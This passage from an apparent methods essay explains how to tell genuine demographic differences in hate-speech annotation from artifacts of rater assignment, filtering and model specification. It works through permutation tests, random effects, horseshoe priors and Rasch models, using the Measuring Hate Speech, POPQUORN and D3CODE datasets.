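Another problem is that merging rare categories can hide who supplied the ratings. Maurer and colleagues kept their regression manageable by putting the less common combinations of races into a single "multiracial" category. Such a category might look large enough with 60 people, even though three people of one background supplied nearly all its ratings of feature-rich text. It is therefore better to count the original answers before merging them.

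### Comparing the raters of different items

Counting gives an estimate of both the uneven assignment and the group's leniency, which together produce a false effect. The leniency estimate should use only ordinary items, because ratings of feature-rich items may include a real reaction to the feature.

Suppose the group's four members supplied 48 of the 800 ratings of feature-rich items (6%) and 32 of the 3,200 ratings of ordinary ones (1%) in the dataset of 1,000 items. Suppose also that they call ordinary items hateful 20 percentage points less often than other people do. The mismatch then changes the apparent effect of the feature by $(0.06 - 0.01) \times (-0.20) = -0.01$, or minus one percentage point. If feature-rich items look ten points less hateful than ordinary ones, this group's leniency explains about a tenth of the gap.

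An apparent interaction needs a comparison *within* the group. For the earlier group with two lenient members, we can weight the pair's 10% rate on ordinary comments and the other members' 40% by how many feature-rich comments they rated. If nobody reacted to the feature, we would expect the group's rate on those comments to be

$$\frac{20 \times 10\% + 5 \times 40\%}{25} = 16\%.$$

This is exactly the rate in the example, so the mix of members explains the whole gap. If the actual rate had been 2%, the mix would have left most of the gap unexplained. With real data the prediction is rough, since each person's rate comes from about a dozen ratings.

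It is also worth counting how people outside the group rated the same comments, in case the comments were simply mild.

### Shuffling who belongs to the group

Any small group of people will differ somewhat from everyone else. A *permutation test* estimates how often a random group of the same size would differ as much as the group being studied. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keep each person's ratings together, and recalculate the effect. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled groups show an effect at least as large as the real one. They chose this method because common tests are valid only for independent data, and ratings by the same person or of the same item are related.

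Here is an example small enough to do by hand. Take eight annotators, two of them in the group, and calculate how much higher or lower each person rates feature-rich items than ordinary ones:

| | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Group members | −0.9, −0.5 |
| Everyone else | −0.7, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 |

The two members average −0.7. There are 28 ways to pick two people from eight, and two of these pairs average −0.7 or lower: the two members and the pair with −0.9 and −0.7. So a random pair would look at least this tolerant of the feature 2 times in 28, or about 7% of the time. If each person had rated ten feature-rich items and we shuffled individual ratings instead, the test would treat the two members' 20 ratings as if they came from 20 independent people, which could make the same effect look far less likely to be chance.

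A low probability means the group's ratings would be unusual for a random set of people. Group membership may not be the reason, because the members may have rated unusual comments. A high probability means chance is enough to explain the ratings, but with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected.

Rebuilt batches help to rule out unusual comments as the explanation for a group's ratings. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling whole blocks of data from shuffling within blocks. We can combine the two by keeping each person's ratings together and swapping profiles only between people who rated the same batch. We then compare only people who saw identical comments, but fewer shuffles are possible. If a batch has five raters and one belongs to the group, membership can be reassigned in only five ways. Two such batches give 25 combinations,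 so the p-value can't fall below 4% however extreme the ratings are. Three batches give 125 combinations and a minimum of 0.8%.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also compare real groups with random ones of the same size, but they draw new random groups for each comment. This holds the comment fixed, but one person's ratings of different comments can end up in different random groups. An unusual annotator who rated 20 comments can therefore count as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

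Testing 20 groups on 30 features takes 600 tests, and about 30 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues report their results with and without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass.

One result in *GRASP* shows why the correction and the number of raters both matter. In D3CODE, raters who identified as neither men nor women agreed with each other about 2.2 times as much as with other raters, one of the highest ratios in the study. Only 41 of the 4,309 raters were in this group, and the dataset has about 130 sets of items. If the 41 were spread at random across those sets, only about six pairs would have rated the same items. The text of *GRASP* describes the result as significant after correction, but the results table marks it as significant only before correction.

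### Counting again after every filter

All these counts should be repeated on the data before and after filtering. For Measuring Hate Speech, the totals at each stage are:

| Stage | Comments | Annotators | Ratings | Hindu annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 50,070 | 11,143 | not reported | not reported |
| Public release | 39,565 | 7,912 | 135,556 | 37 |
| After Maurer and colleagues' filtering | 3,556 | 1,385 | 17,693 | 6 or 7 (estimate) |

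The collection totals come from Sachdeva and colleagues, and the release totals come from Hugging Face. An effect that appears only in the bottom row may come from the filtering. If it appears at every stage with data, the later filters didn't create it, but the original assignment might have.

Teams also filter the same data differently. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) drops annotators with fewer than 20 ratings from a hate speech dataset that appears to be Measuring Hate Speech. Annotators in the public release average about 17 ratings, so this rule would probably remove most of them, whereas Maurer and colleagues' minimum of ten would not.

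Kumar and colleagues' 17,280 participants supplied about 538,000 ratings, an average of 31 each. After Maurer and colleagues filtered the data, the average was 20, exactly one batch. This is probably because people who took the survey more than once had more chances to give conflicting personal details, so the filter removed them more often. The filter also required three annotators per comment, but the remaining comments average only 2.3 ratings, so later steps must have removed some of the annotators counted by the filter.

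Deleting "I don't understand" answers can also change the mix of raters. In D3CODE, women said they didn't understand a message about 5% of the time and men about 3%. The rate was about 6% in North America and 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. If slang caused much of the confusion, deleting these answers would especially change who remains on slang-heavy items.

The most worrying filters remove annotators for disagreeing with others. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three argument-rating datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with their fellow annotators. If a group does react differently, this kind of filter removes the members whose ratings show the difference.

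### When only aggregated labels are public

If a dataset includes only one label per item, outside researchers can't tell who rated which items. They can still measure whether the feature correlates with the label and whether most items rich in that feature came from one source, which would suggest an item-sampling artifact. If the spread of labels is public, they can also see which items raters disagreed on, but not who disagreed.

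A published agreement score can't replace information about who rated which items, because four lenient raters will agree about a nasty comment. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, likewise warn against treating agreement as evidence of validity.

The best option is to ask the dataset's builders for the individual ratings or a table of counts. If they can't provide either, a researcher can pay new people to rate a few hundred feature-rich and ordinary items, with each item assigned to raters at random. If the new ratings show a much smaller gap between the two kinds of item, the original raters are a likely cause of the original gap, provided the instructions and the pool of annotators are similar to the original ones.

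### Whether to publish annotator-level data

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz argue that dataset builders should publish every rating, because merging them hides some people's views more than others'. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of the 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but their test has about 2,390 observations and they list only 1,481 annotators. Either the test counted some annotators more than once or one of the figures is wrong.

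They also want builders to publish annotators' characteristics when they can do so responsibly, and to document how they assigned items to annotators. Documenting the assignment would help with every check above and poses little privacy risk.

Publishing annotators' characteristics is riskier. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that even identifiers linking people to their ratings may raise privacy concerns in sensitive tasks, and that questions about matters such as sexual orientation can expose people to discrimination. It found that asking about people's online preferences was a useful and less invasive way to predict their ratings. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because collecting this information is unsafe for annotators in many countries.

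People can often be identified even after their names are removed. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites an estimate that 15 attributes could identify 99.98% of Americans. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of tools for anonymizing text, emphasizes that rare values and unusual combinations make people especially easy to identify. AI has also made it easier to identify people from what they write or say. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a language model with web search could often find the publication that a scientist had discussed in an anonymous interview. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), models identified about half of the professors in a set of transcripts, but only 6% of the actors. These results don't apply directly to ratings, which contain no such text, but they are a good reason to leave out free-text answers, such as the definitions of toxicity that Kumar and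 colleagues collected.

The two sides are hardest to reconcile over small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify and whose results most need checking.

Publishing anonymous annotator identifiers without demographics is a reasonable compromise, and *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) shows that researchers can model individual annotators this way. With batch identifiers as well, researchers could find out whether lenient people rated most of the misspelled comments, but they couldn't check a claim about Hindu annotators. If the link between people and ratings is removed altogether, annotators can no longer withdraw their data, as noted in a sample answer in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting datasets.

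For claims about groups, dataset builders could keep annotators' characteristics private and publish only how many people from each group rated each kind of item. They could report any count below ten as "fewer than ten". This would protect the annotators, and readers would still know not to draw conclusions about a group from so few people's ratings.

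## Fitting a statistical model that separates annotators from items

A regression can estimate many effects of texts and people together, with a separate baseline for each annotator and each item, whereas counting deals with one group and one feature at a time. Maurer and colleagues used such a regression to find the link between Hindu annotators and non-standard text, so the strength of that evidence depends on what the regression included.

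### Building the regression term by term

The earlier equation split a rating into the level of the item, the baseline of the annotator and noise. A regression tries to explain the first two with things we can measure. Take one item feature, $x_i$, such as the share of X tokens in comment $i$, and one annotator characteristic, $z_a$, which is 1 for Hindu annotators and 0 for everyone else:

$$y_{ia} = \beta_0 + \beta x_i + \gamma z_a + \delta x_i z_a + u_i + v_a + e_{ia}.$$

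- $\beta$ is the effect of the feature for annotators outside the group.
- $\gamma$ is the difference between the group and other annotators on text with an average amount of the feature, if $x_i$ counts standard deviations from the average.
- $\delta$ is the interaction, meaning how much that difference changes as the feature increases.
- $u_i$ is the random intercept of the item: how much higher people rate this comment than its features predict.
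- $v_a$ is the random intercept of the annotator: how much higher this person rates than their characteristics predict.
- $e_{ia}$ is the remaining noise.

Suppose $\beta_0 = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = -0.2$ and $\delta = -0.3$ on a five-point scale. For a comment with an average share of X tokens, the model predicts a rating of 2.0 from other annotators and 1.8 from Hindu annotators. For a comment two standard deviations above average, it predicts 2.2 and 1.4. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8 points because of the interaction.

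The intercepts are "random" because the model treats the annotators and items as samples from larger pools, and estimates how much baselines vary in each pool. That estimate determines how far it pulls each baseline towards the average. If baselines have a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma_e$, someone with $n$ ratings keeps roughly this fraction of their apparent leniency:

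$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

With $\sigma_v = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e = 0.8$, an annotator with 13 ratings keeps 84%, and a comment with five ratings and the same spread of baselines keeps 66%. A researcher can largely prevent the rest from leaking into the interaction by subtracting, from each comment's feature value, the average value across the comments that the same annotator rated. The interaction then depends on how each annotator's ratings change from one comment to another.

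Maurer and colleagues fitted a much larger version of this equation. They began with 327 linguistic features, ranging from word length to the emotional intensity of the vocabulary, and added counts of words from several lists of slurs and insults. Many of the linguistic features overlap, so they grouped those that correlated at 0.5 or more and kept one from each group. This left 113 features for POPQUORN. They then added the annotators' characteristics, pairs of characteristics such as age and ideology, and pairs of a feature and a characteristic.

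### Choosing among hundreds of effects

If a researcher tests 677 effects with ordinary 90% intervals and none of them exists, about 68 intervals will exclude zero by chance. This is why Maurer and colleagues' regression shrinks uncertain effects.

Their regression is Bayesian, so it begins with a *prior*, a distribution that states how plausible each possible size of an effect is before the model sees the data. They chose the horseshoe prior. In its basic form, the prior for effect $j$ is

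$$\beta_j \sim N(0, \tau^2\lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j \sim C^+(0,1).$$

All the effects share $\tau$, which is small when most effects are negligible and shrinks them all towards zero. Each effect also has its own $\lambda_j$, which can offset this shrinkage. Each $\lambda_j$ has a half-Cauchy distribution, which favours small values but has a very long tail, so a few effects can be large.

If the data alone suggest an estimate $b$ with standard error $s$, the model shrinks it to about

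$$b \times \frac{\tau^2\lambda_j^2}{\tau^2\lambda_j^2 + s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.05$, an estimate of 0.04 is less than one standard error from zero, so a small $\lambda_j$ is plausible. If $\tau\lambda_j$ is 0.01, the estimate shrinks to less than 0.002. An estimate of 0.40 is eight standard errors from zero, which makes a large $\lambda_j$ much more plausible. If $\tau\lambda_j$ is 0.5, the estimate shrinks only to 0.396. The horseshoe prior is named for the distribution of this shrinkage factor, which under simple settings has peaks near 0 and 1 and looks like a horseshoe.

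No effect ever reaches exactly zero, so Maurer and colleagues say that an effect "survives" if its 90% *credible interval* excludes zero. The effect has a 90% probability of lying in this interval, given the model, the prior and the data.

Seven of 455 effects survived in POPQUORN and 15 of 677 in Measuring Hate Speech. No annotator characteristic survived on its own in either dataset. Some of the text effects are obvious, such as higher ratings for comments with more ethnic slurs. Others could be explained only by reading the comments. In POPQUORN, words about moral failings were associated with lower offensiveness ratings because many of the comments containing them were ironic or argued about ethics. In Measuring Hate Speech, age interacted with ideology. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

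Two other effects that survived in that corpus are harder to believe. One is a quadratic, U-shaped link between education and the number of hedges, such as "maybe". The other is a cubic link between ideology and words that express surprise, so the effect can change direction twice between very liberal and very conservative. Real reactions could have such shapes, but a steady trend would be easier to explain.

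We can't infer from the figure of 68 how many of the 15 remaining effects are false. The horseshoe prior should produce far fewer false positives than ordinary intervals would, but Maurer and colleagues don't report how many. The count of 677 is also uncertain, because they mention up to 5,264 effects in a model in their introduction but list at most 1,652 in their table.

A permutation test could estimate the number of false survivors, but each shuffle would require refitting the model. The seven models in the study took 57.65 days in total to fit, ranging from 4.2 days for POPQUORN to 12.2 days for one half of D3CODE. The Measuring Hate Speech model took 10.6 days, so a hundred shuffles run one after another would take almost three years.

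The horseshoe prior also can't correct a mistake elsewhere in the model. It shrinks an effect toward zero unless the estimate is large compared with its uncertainty. If the model understates that uncertainty, a chance effect can avoid being shrunk.

### What annotator intercepts did to the POPQUORN results

A model without annotator intercepts understates the uncertainty of group differences. In their original regression on POPQUORN, for example, Pei and Jurgens gave each comment a random intercept but gave annotators none. They reported that Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than all other racial groups did, that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, and that non-binary people gave lower ratings than men and women.

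Maurer and colleagues reran this regression with item intercepts alone, then added annotator intercepts. In the first version, 14 of the 16 coefficients for annotator groups were significant, including at least one each for race, age, gender and education. None was significant after annotator intercepts were added. Shrinkage can't explain the change, because both versions were ordinary regressions without a horseshoe prior. The table gives six of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

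| Group | Compared with | Item intercepts only | *p* | Item and annotator intercepts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 (0.060) | 0.0001 | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
| Black | Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | <0.0001 | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | <0.0001 | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | <0.0001 | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |
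| Aged 60–64 | Over 65 | 0.196 (0.051) | 0.0001 | 0.190 (0.180) | 0.29 |
| Graduate degree | College degree | 0.066 (0.027) | 0.01 | 0.067 (0.095) | 0.48 |

(Pei and Jurgens found no significant effect of education because they compared each level with a high school education, whereas the reanalysis compared them with a college degree.)

None of the 16 coefficients changed by more than 0.01, but their standard errors all grew to about 3.6 times their former size. The coefficients stayed almost the same because nearly everyone rated about 50 comments, so each person has about the same influence on a group's average whether the model counts ratings or people.

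The standard errors grew because the first model had treated about 13,000 ratings as 13,000 separate pieces of evidence about groups. If a Black annotator happens to be strict, all 50 of that person's ratings are high, but they tell us about only one Black annotator. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, give an approximate formula for how far a simple regression understates the variance of an estimate when the data come in clusters:

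$$1 + \rho_x\,\rho_u\,(\bar{n} - 1).$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of ratings per person, $\rho_u$ is the correlation between the errors in one person's ratings, and $\rho_x$ is the correlation of the predictor within a person. Race is the same for all of a person's ratings, so $\rho_x = 1$. Standard errors 3.56 times as large correspond to a variance 12.7 times as large, which, with 50 ratings per person, gives a $\rho_u$ of about 0.24. So roughly a quarter of the variation that remains after accounting for the comments comes from differences between people's baselines. For comparing groups, the 13,000 ratings provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, or four per person.

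We can also estimate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of annotators' baselines. The regression used 246 annotators, about half of them women. The standard error of a difference between two halves of $N$ people is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and the reanalysis gives 0.072 for women compared with men. That implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.57 points, close to the half a point assumed in earlier examples. By similar reasoning, the standard error for Hispanic annotators implies that there were only about five of them, although their coefficient is the largest in the table.

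POPQUORN has too few annotators for the reanalysis to show whether the groups rate alike. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a difference of half a point. Each race coefficient also compares a group only with Asian annotators. The estimates for Black and Hispanic annotators are 0.58 points apart, but Maurer and colleagues didn't test that gap or the effect of race as a whole.

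### Treating the texts as a sample

Item intercepts matter for the same reason when a researcher studies how a feature of the text affects ratings. If ten people rate one misspelled comment, they provide ten ratings but only one example of misspelling. The comment may be offensive for reasons unrelated to its spelling, in which case all ten ratings will be high.

Psychologists of language have debated this problem since the 1970s. Barr, Levy and colleagues (*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, 2013) credit a 1973 paper by Clark with persuading researchers that words and sentences have quirks of their own, as participants do. Before that, the standard analysis treated only the participants as a sample. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, 2012) made the same complaint about experiments that use photographs of Black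 and white faces, where researchers seldom consider that they could have picked other photographs. Wolsiefer explains that when an analysis treats only participants as a sample, its results may apply to new participants, but only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

The problem is largest in datasets with many ratings per item, such as D3CODE, which has about 32. If a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between items that the regression doesn't measure, the formula above gives a variance 7.1 times as large, so a regression without item intercepts would make an effect of slang look about 2.7 times as precise as it is. According to Maurer and colleagues, the logistic regression that Kumar and colleagues ran on CTDP had neither item nor annotator intercepts.

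### When people react differently to the same feature

An intercept shifts all of a person's ratings by the same amount, so it can describe someone who rates everything low but not someone who rates only slang low. Barr and colleagues illustrate the difference with seven cats that eat 56 meals of two recipes. An intercept for each cat can capture that some cats eat more of everything. But a cat may also prefer one recipe, and if most of the seven happen to prefer the same one, that recipe will appear to be the better product.

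To allow for such preferences, a model needs a random slope, $w_a$, for each annotator:

$$y_{ia} = \beta_0 + \beta x_i + \gamma z_a + \delta x_i z_a + u_i + v_a + w_a x_i + e_{ia}.$$

Without $w_a$, the model assumes that everyone with the same characteristics reacts to the feature in exactly the same way.

Suppose six annotators from one group give ten feature-rich ratings each. Their personal reactions to the feature vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. A single rating therefore varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1$. If we treat the 60 ratings as independent, the standard error of the group's average reaction is

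$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2 + 0.8^2}{60}} = 0.13.$$

But there are only six personal reactions to average, so the correct standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{6} + \frac{0.8^2}{60}} = 0.27.$$

An apparent effect of 0.4 points falls from 3.1 standard errors to 1.5. With six people, an effect of 1.5 standard errors or more would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The calculation leaves out uncertainty in the baseline (how these people rate ordinary text and how everyone else reacts to the feature), so the true standard error would be even larger.

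More ratings from the same people would hardly help. If each person rated 100 feature-rich comments, the standard error would be 0.25. Lowering it to 0.13 would require 24 group members with ten such ratings each. Most of the estimated six or seven Hindu annotators in Maurer and colleagues' sample must have rated far fewer than ten comments rich in X tokens.

Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, measured how often missing slopes produce a false interaction. He simulated 24 people in two groups, each responding several times under two conditions, with no true interaction between group and condition. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so much more often without random slopes:

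| Responses per person in each condition | Intercepts only | Intercepts and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 8 | 27% | 6% |
| 16 | 40% | 6% |

The average annotator in the filtered Measuring Hate Speech sample gave 13 ratings, which would fall between the first two rows. But we can't apply those rates directly, because Barr's simulated participants gave half their responses in each condition, whereas comments rich in X tokens are probably rare. He also chose how much his participants' reactions varied, and nobody has measured how much annotators vary in their reactions to X tokens.

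Heisig and Schaeffer found the same problem in survey research, where the clusters are countries rather than annotators. They tested 30 interactions between a property of a country and a property of its residents, using real data from 28 countries. When they added the random slope, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error fell by 42% on average. In their simulations, the slope mattered even when little of the variation in slopes between countries was unexplained. With 15 clusters of 500 people and 95% of that variation explained, nominal 95% intervals from models without the random slope contained the true value only 82% of the time. Leaving out the slope didn't generally bias the estimate, but, as in POPQUORN, it made the standard error far too small.

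Comments can also need a random slope for annotator group. Two comments with the same share of X tokens might contain slang from different communities, and a group might understand only one of them. The slope would allow for this. Barr's rule is that such a slope matters only when the same unit has several observations in the same category. Most comments in Measuring Hate Speech have at most one Hindu rater, so the model couldn't separate an unusual reaction to the comment from noise. But POPQUORN has about four women and four men per comment, and one of its surviving interactions links gender to names of people. A test of that interaction should include a slope for gender within each comment.

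### Whether to include every slope

Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because they saw no strong theoretical basis for them and because the computation was infeasible. The computational reason is convincing for a model with hundreds of effects, but the theoretical one is not, since they emphasise how much individuals vary within groups and concede elsewhere that one can argue for slopes in their setup.

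Researchers disagree about how many slopes a model should have. Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* model, which includes every random effect the design allows, for testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They found that intercept-only models can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives, while maximal models lose little power to detect real effects. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that intercept-only models may produce more false positives, but argue that this must be weighed against the power lost with a maximal model. A model with more slopes than the data can support may also produce no answer, or one that nobody can interpret.

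This dispute matters less for checking a single suspicious interaction. In Barr's simulations of a more complex design, including only the slope for the interaction brought false positives down to about 5–6%. Including the other slopes but omitting that one was worse than including none. So a researcher could fit a small model of the Hindu interaction with few other effects, intercepts for annotators and items, and one random slope for X tokens. If the researcher assumes that reactions vary by the same amount within every group, the model can estimate this variation from all 1,385 annotators instead of the six or seven Hindu ones. The small model should also be far quicker to fit than one with 677 effects.

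The researcher should also check for extreme comments, because they strongly influence the estimated slope. If the average share of X tokens is 1%, with a standard deviation of 4%, a five-word comment with three X tokens is almost 15 standard deviations above average. In a simple regression, the information a rating provides about the slope grows with the square of this distance, so one rating of that comment provides as much as over 200 ratings of comments one standard deviation above average. A few such comments can determine the result even in a model with random intercepts and slopes. Refitting the model without those comments, or replacing the share with two or three broad levels, would show whether they do.

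### Adjusting for severity with a Rasch model

The builders of Measuring Hate Speech had a method of their own for separating annotators from comments. Kennedy and colleagues used a many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more strictly than others. Let $p_{iqak}$ be the probability that annotator $a$ gives answer $k$ to question $q$ about comment $i$. The model is

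$$\log\frac{p_{iqak}}{p_{iqa(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_a - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one. $\theta_i$ is the hatefulness of the comment, and $\delta_q$ is the difficulty of the question, which varies because fewer comments call for genocide than contain an insult. $\tau_k$ is the threshold for the answer. $\alpha_a$ is the annotator's "severity". The minus sign gives this word an unexpected meaning, since an annotator with a high severity has a higher bar for hatefulness and gives fewer hateful answers.

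The score $\theta_i$ is a better label than a plain average because it adjusts for who rated the comment. If two comments receive the same answers but one had annotators who rarely call anything hateful, that comment gets the higher score. This adjustment should remove much of the artifact that arises when generally lenient people happen to rate most of the misspelled comments. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for both the comment scores and the severities. Maurer and colleagues' regression used the annotators' direct answers to the hate speech question instead of these scores.

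The log-odds scale also keeps the difference in severity between two annotators constant across comments. On an ordinary rating scale, two people with different standards can't differ much on a comment that almost everyone finds harmless. Suppose one annotator's log-odds of calling any comment hateful are 1 lower than another's. When the stricter annotator has a 50% chance of calling a comment hateful, the more lenient one has a 27% chance. When the stricter one has a 5% chance, the more lenient one has a 2% chance. The gap shrinks from 23 percentage points to three, although the difference in severity in the Rasch model is 1 in both cases. A regression on the raw ratings could therefore show a spurious interaction between annotator severity and any feature that is common in mild comments.

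Maurer and colleagues treated ratings as continuous numbers, which leaves them open to this mistake. On POPQUORN, their estimates correlated at more than 0.91 with those from an ordinal model, which suggests that the general pattern holds, though a few effects could still change. They didn't repeat this comparison on Measuring Hate Speech, where the scale has only three points.

The Rasch model can't remove an annotator-item interaction, however, because it gives each annotator a single severity. Take two annotators, $a$ and $b$, who answer the same question about the same comment. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

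$$\alpha_b - \alpha_a.$$

The comment has dropped out, so the model assumes that the difference between these two people is the same for every comment.

Now suppose an annotator has ordinary standards except for slang, where their log-odds of giving a more hateful answer are 1 lower than other people's. They rate 13 comments, three of which contain slang. The correct severity is 1 for the slang and 0 for the rest, but the model fits a single severity for each annotator, which will be about $3/13 = 0.23$. It therefore corrects less than a quarter of the difference on slang, and wrongly treats the annotator as slightly lenient on the other ten comments.

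*Rating the Raters* adds the missing terms in a study of nine language models that rated comments from the corpus. One version gives each model a separate adjustment for each of 14 groups that a comment might target:

$$\log\frac{p_{iqak}}{p_{iqa(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_a - \tau_k - \beta_{am},$$

where $m$ is the targeted group. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models had a lower bar for hatefulness when comments targeted Muslims, for example, which a single severity per model would have hidden.

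This worked because there were only nine raters and the researchers had each one rate up to 5,990 comments. People in the public corpus rated about 17 each. Giving each of those 7,912 people 14 adjustments would add more than 110,000 parameters to a model fitted to 135,556 ratings. Random slopes are more practical for human annotators because they estimate how much people's reactions vary and pull each person's estimate towards the average. They could be added to a Rasch model as easily as to an ordinary regression.

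If a model has no terms for how each annotator reacts to particular kinds of text, an annotator who reacts differently to slang can look careless. No single severity level fits their answers, so their ratings appear erratic. Kennedy and colleagues' filter for erratic annotators may therefore have removed some people who reacted consistently but unusually to one kind of text.

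## Deciding whether a flagged effect is an artifact or a real disagreement

A regression can flag an effect without showing where it came from. Four checks help to tell an artifact from a real disagreement. A researcher can read the items, count the annotators whose ratings produce the effect, find out whether anyone had predicted it, and repeat the rating with new annotators and new items. It makes sense to start with reading and counting, which take an afternoon, and to leave the new ratings for last because they cost money.

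### Reading the items and counting the people

Reading the comments helps prevent misunderstandings about what a feature measures. In Measuring Hate Speech, for example, Maurer and colleagues found that words associated with smell helped predict the ratings. The comments show why, since these words include "trash" and "shit". In POPQUORN, one of the comments with a high share of words for moral failings merely calls some people "filthy rich".

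A reader who already knows the result can explain almost any effect. If Hindu annotators had rated slang as *more* hateful than other people did, someone could have explained that just as easily. A fairer method is to hide the ratings, mix the flagged comments with ordinary ones, and ask readers to predict which group would react differently to which comments. If they can't, an explanation made after seeing the ratings deserves little weight.

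The next step is to check the counts of ratings and people described earlier. It also helps to remove each group member in turn and recalculate the effect. Suppose six members' ratings of feature-rich text differ from their ratings of ordinary text by −1.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 points. The average difference is −0.3, but without the first person it is −0.06, so most of the group effect comes from one person. That person's reaction may be sincere, but it is weak evidence about the other five.

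### Whether anyone predicted the effect

An effect that someone predicted is much more credible than one found by searching through many. Suppose a regression tests 1,000 interactions, of which only 10 are real. It detects half of the real ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest. It will flag about five real effects and ten false ones, so a flagged effect has only a one in three chance of being real. Suppose instead that a researcher tests ten interactions that earlier work gave good reason to expect, and five of them are real. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the regression will flag on average 2.5 real effects and 0.05 false ones, so about 98% of the flagged effects will be real.

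In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) began with predictions based on social psychology. They expected conservatives, and people who score high on a scale of racist beliefs, to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic than other people do, and to rate posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as more toxic.

They tested this in two studies that both largely rule out a mismatch between raters and items. In the 15-post study, 641 people rated every post, so nobody received an unusual selection. In the 571-post study, 173 people each rated some of the posts, but every post had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The table shows how annotators' beliefs related to their ratings of how *racist* a post was. The columns use different measures, so only the signs and significance are comparable.

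| Annotator characteristic and type of post | 15-post study (correlation) | 571-post study (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs, anti-Black posts | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| Conservative politics, anti-Black posts | −0.44 | Not significant |
| Racist beliefs, African American English | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics, African American English | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.21 |

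In both studies, people with higher scores for racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. General leniency can't explain this, because lenient people would also have given low ratings to posts in African American English. In the 15-post study, people with high scores for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist than other people did, but rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist.

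The evidence on political leaning is less consistent. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist only in the 15-post study, and their higher ratings of African American English were clear only in the 571-post study. The correlations of 0.08 and 0.09 each account for less than 1% of the variation between people, compared with about a third for the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts. Contrary to Sap and colleagues' prediction, white and Black annotators did not clearly differ in how they rated African American English. I would treat the dialect results as tentative.

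Differences in design make the two studies harder to compare. The 15-post study had only five anti-Black posts, all chosen by hand, so it is weak evidence about other posts. The 571-post study had 113, but it measured each attitude with a single question instead of a full scale. A noisier measure would weaken the associations even if nothing else had changed. The 571-post study's regression also included a separate baseline for each participant but not for each post.

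The interaction between age and hateful words in POPQUORN has weaker support. Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words had little effect on younger annotators' ratings, but that the effect grew steadily with age. The 262 annotators were of all ages and rated about 50 comments each, so a handful of unusual annotators are less likely to have produced this result. It also fits the 15-post study, in which people with more traditional values rated swearing as more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). But traditional values are not the same as age, the interaction came out of a search through 455 effects, and the regression had no random slopes. The age difference is a good candidate for a new test, but it is not yet established.

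### Repeating the analysis with new annotators

The best way to test an effect is to collect new ratings, but splitting a large dataset can approximate this. D3CODE has about 32 ratings per item, so Maurer and colleagues randomly split its annotators into two halves that had similar characteristics and had rated the same items. They fitted a separate regression to each half and compared which effects held in each.

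Roughly half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. One was the effect of *care*, which measures how much an annotator values protecting vulnerable people from harm. An interaction between Egyptian annotators and abusive words survived in only one half. If the 21 countries supplied equal numbers of annotators, each half had about 100 Egyptians, so this effect didn't reappear even though it was based on far more people than the Hindu one.

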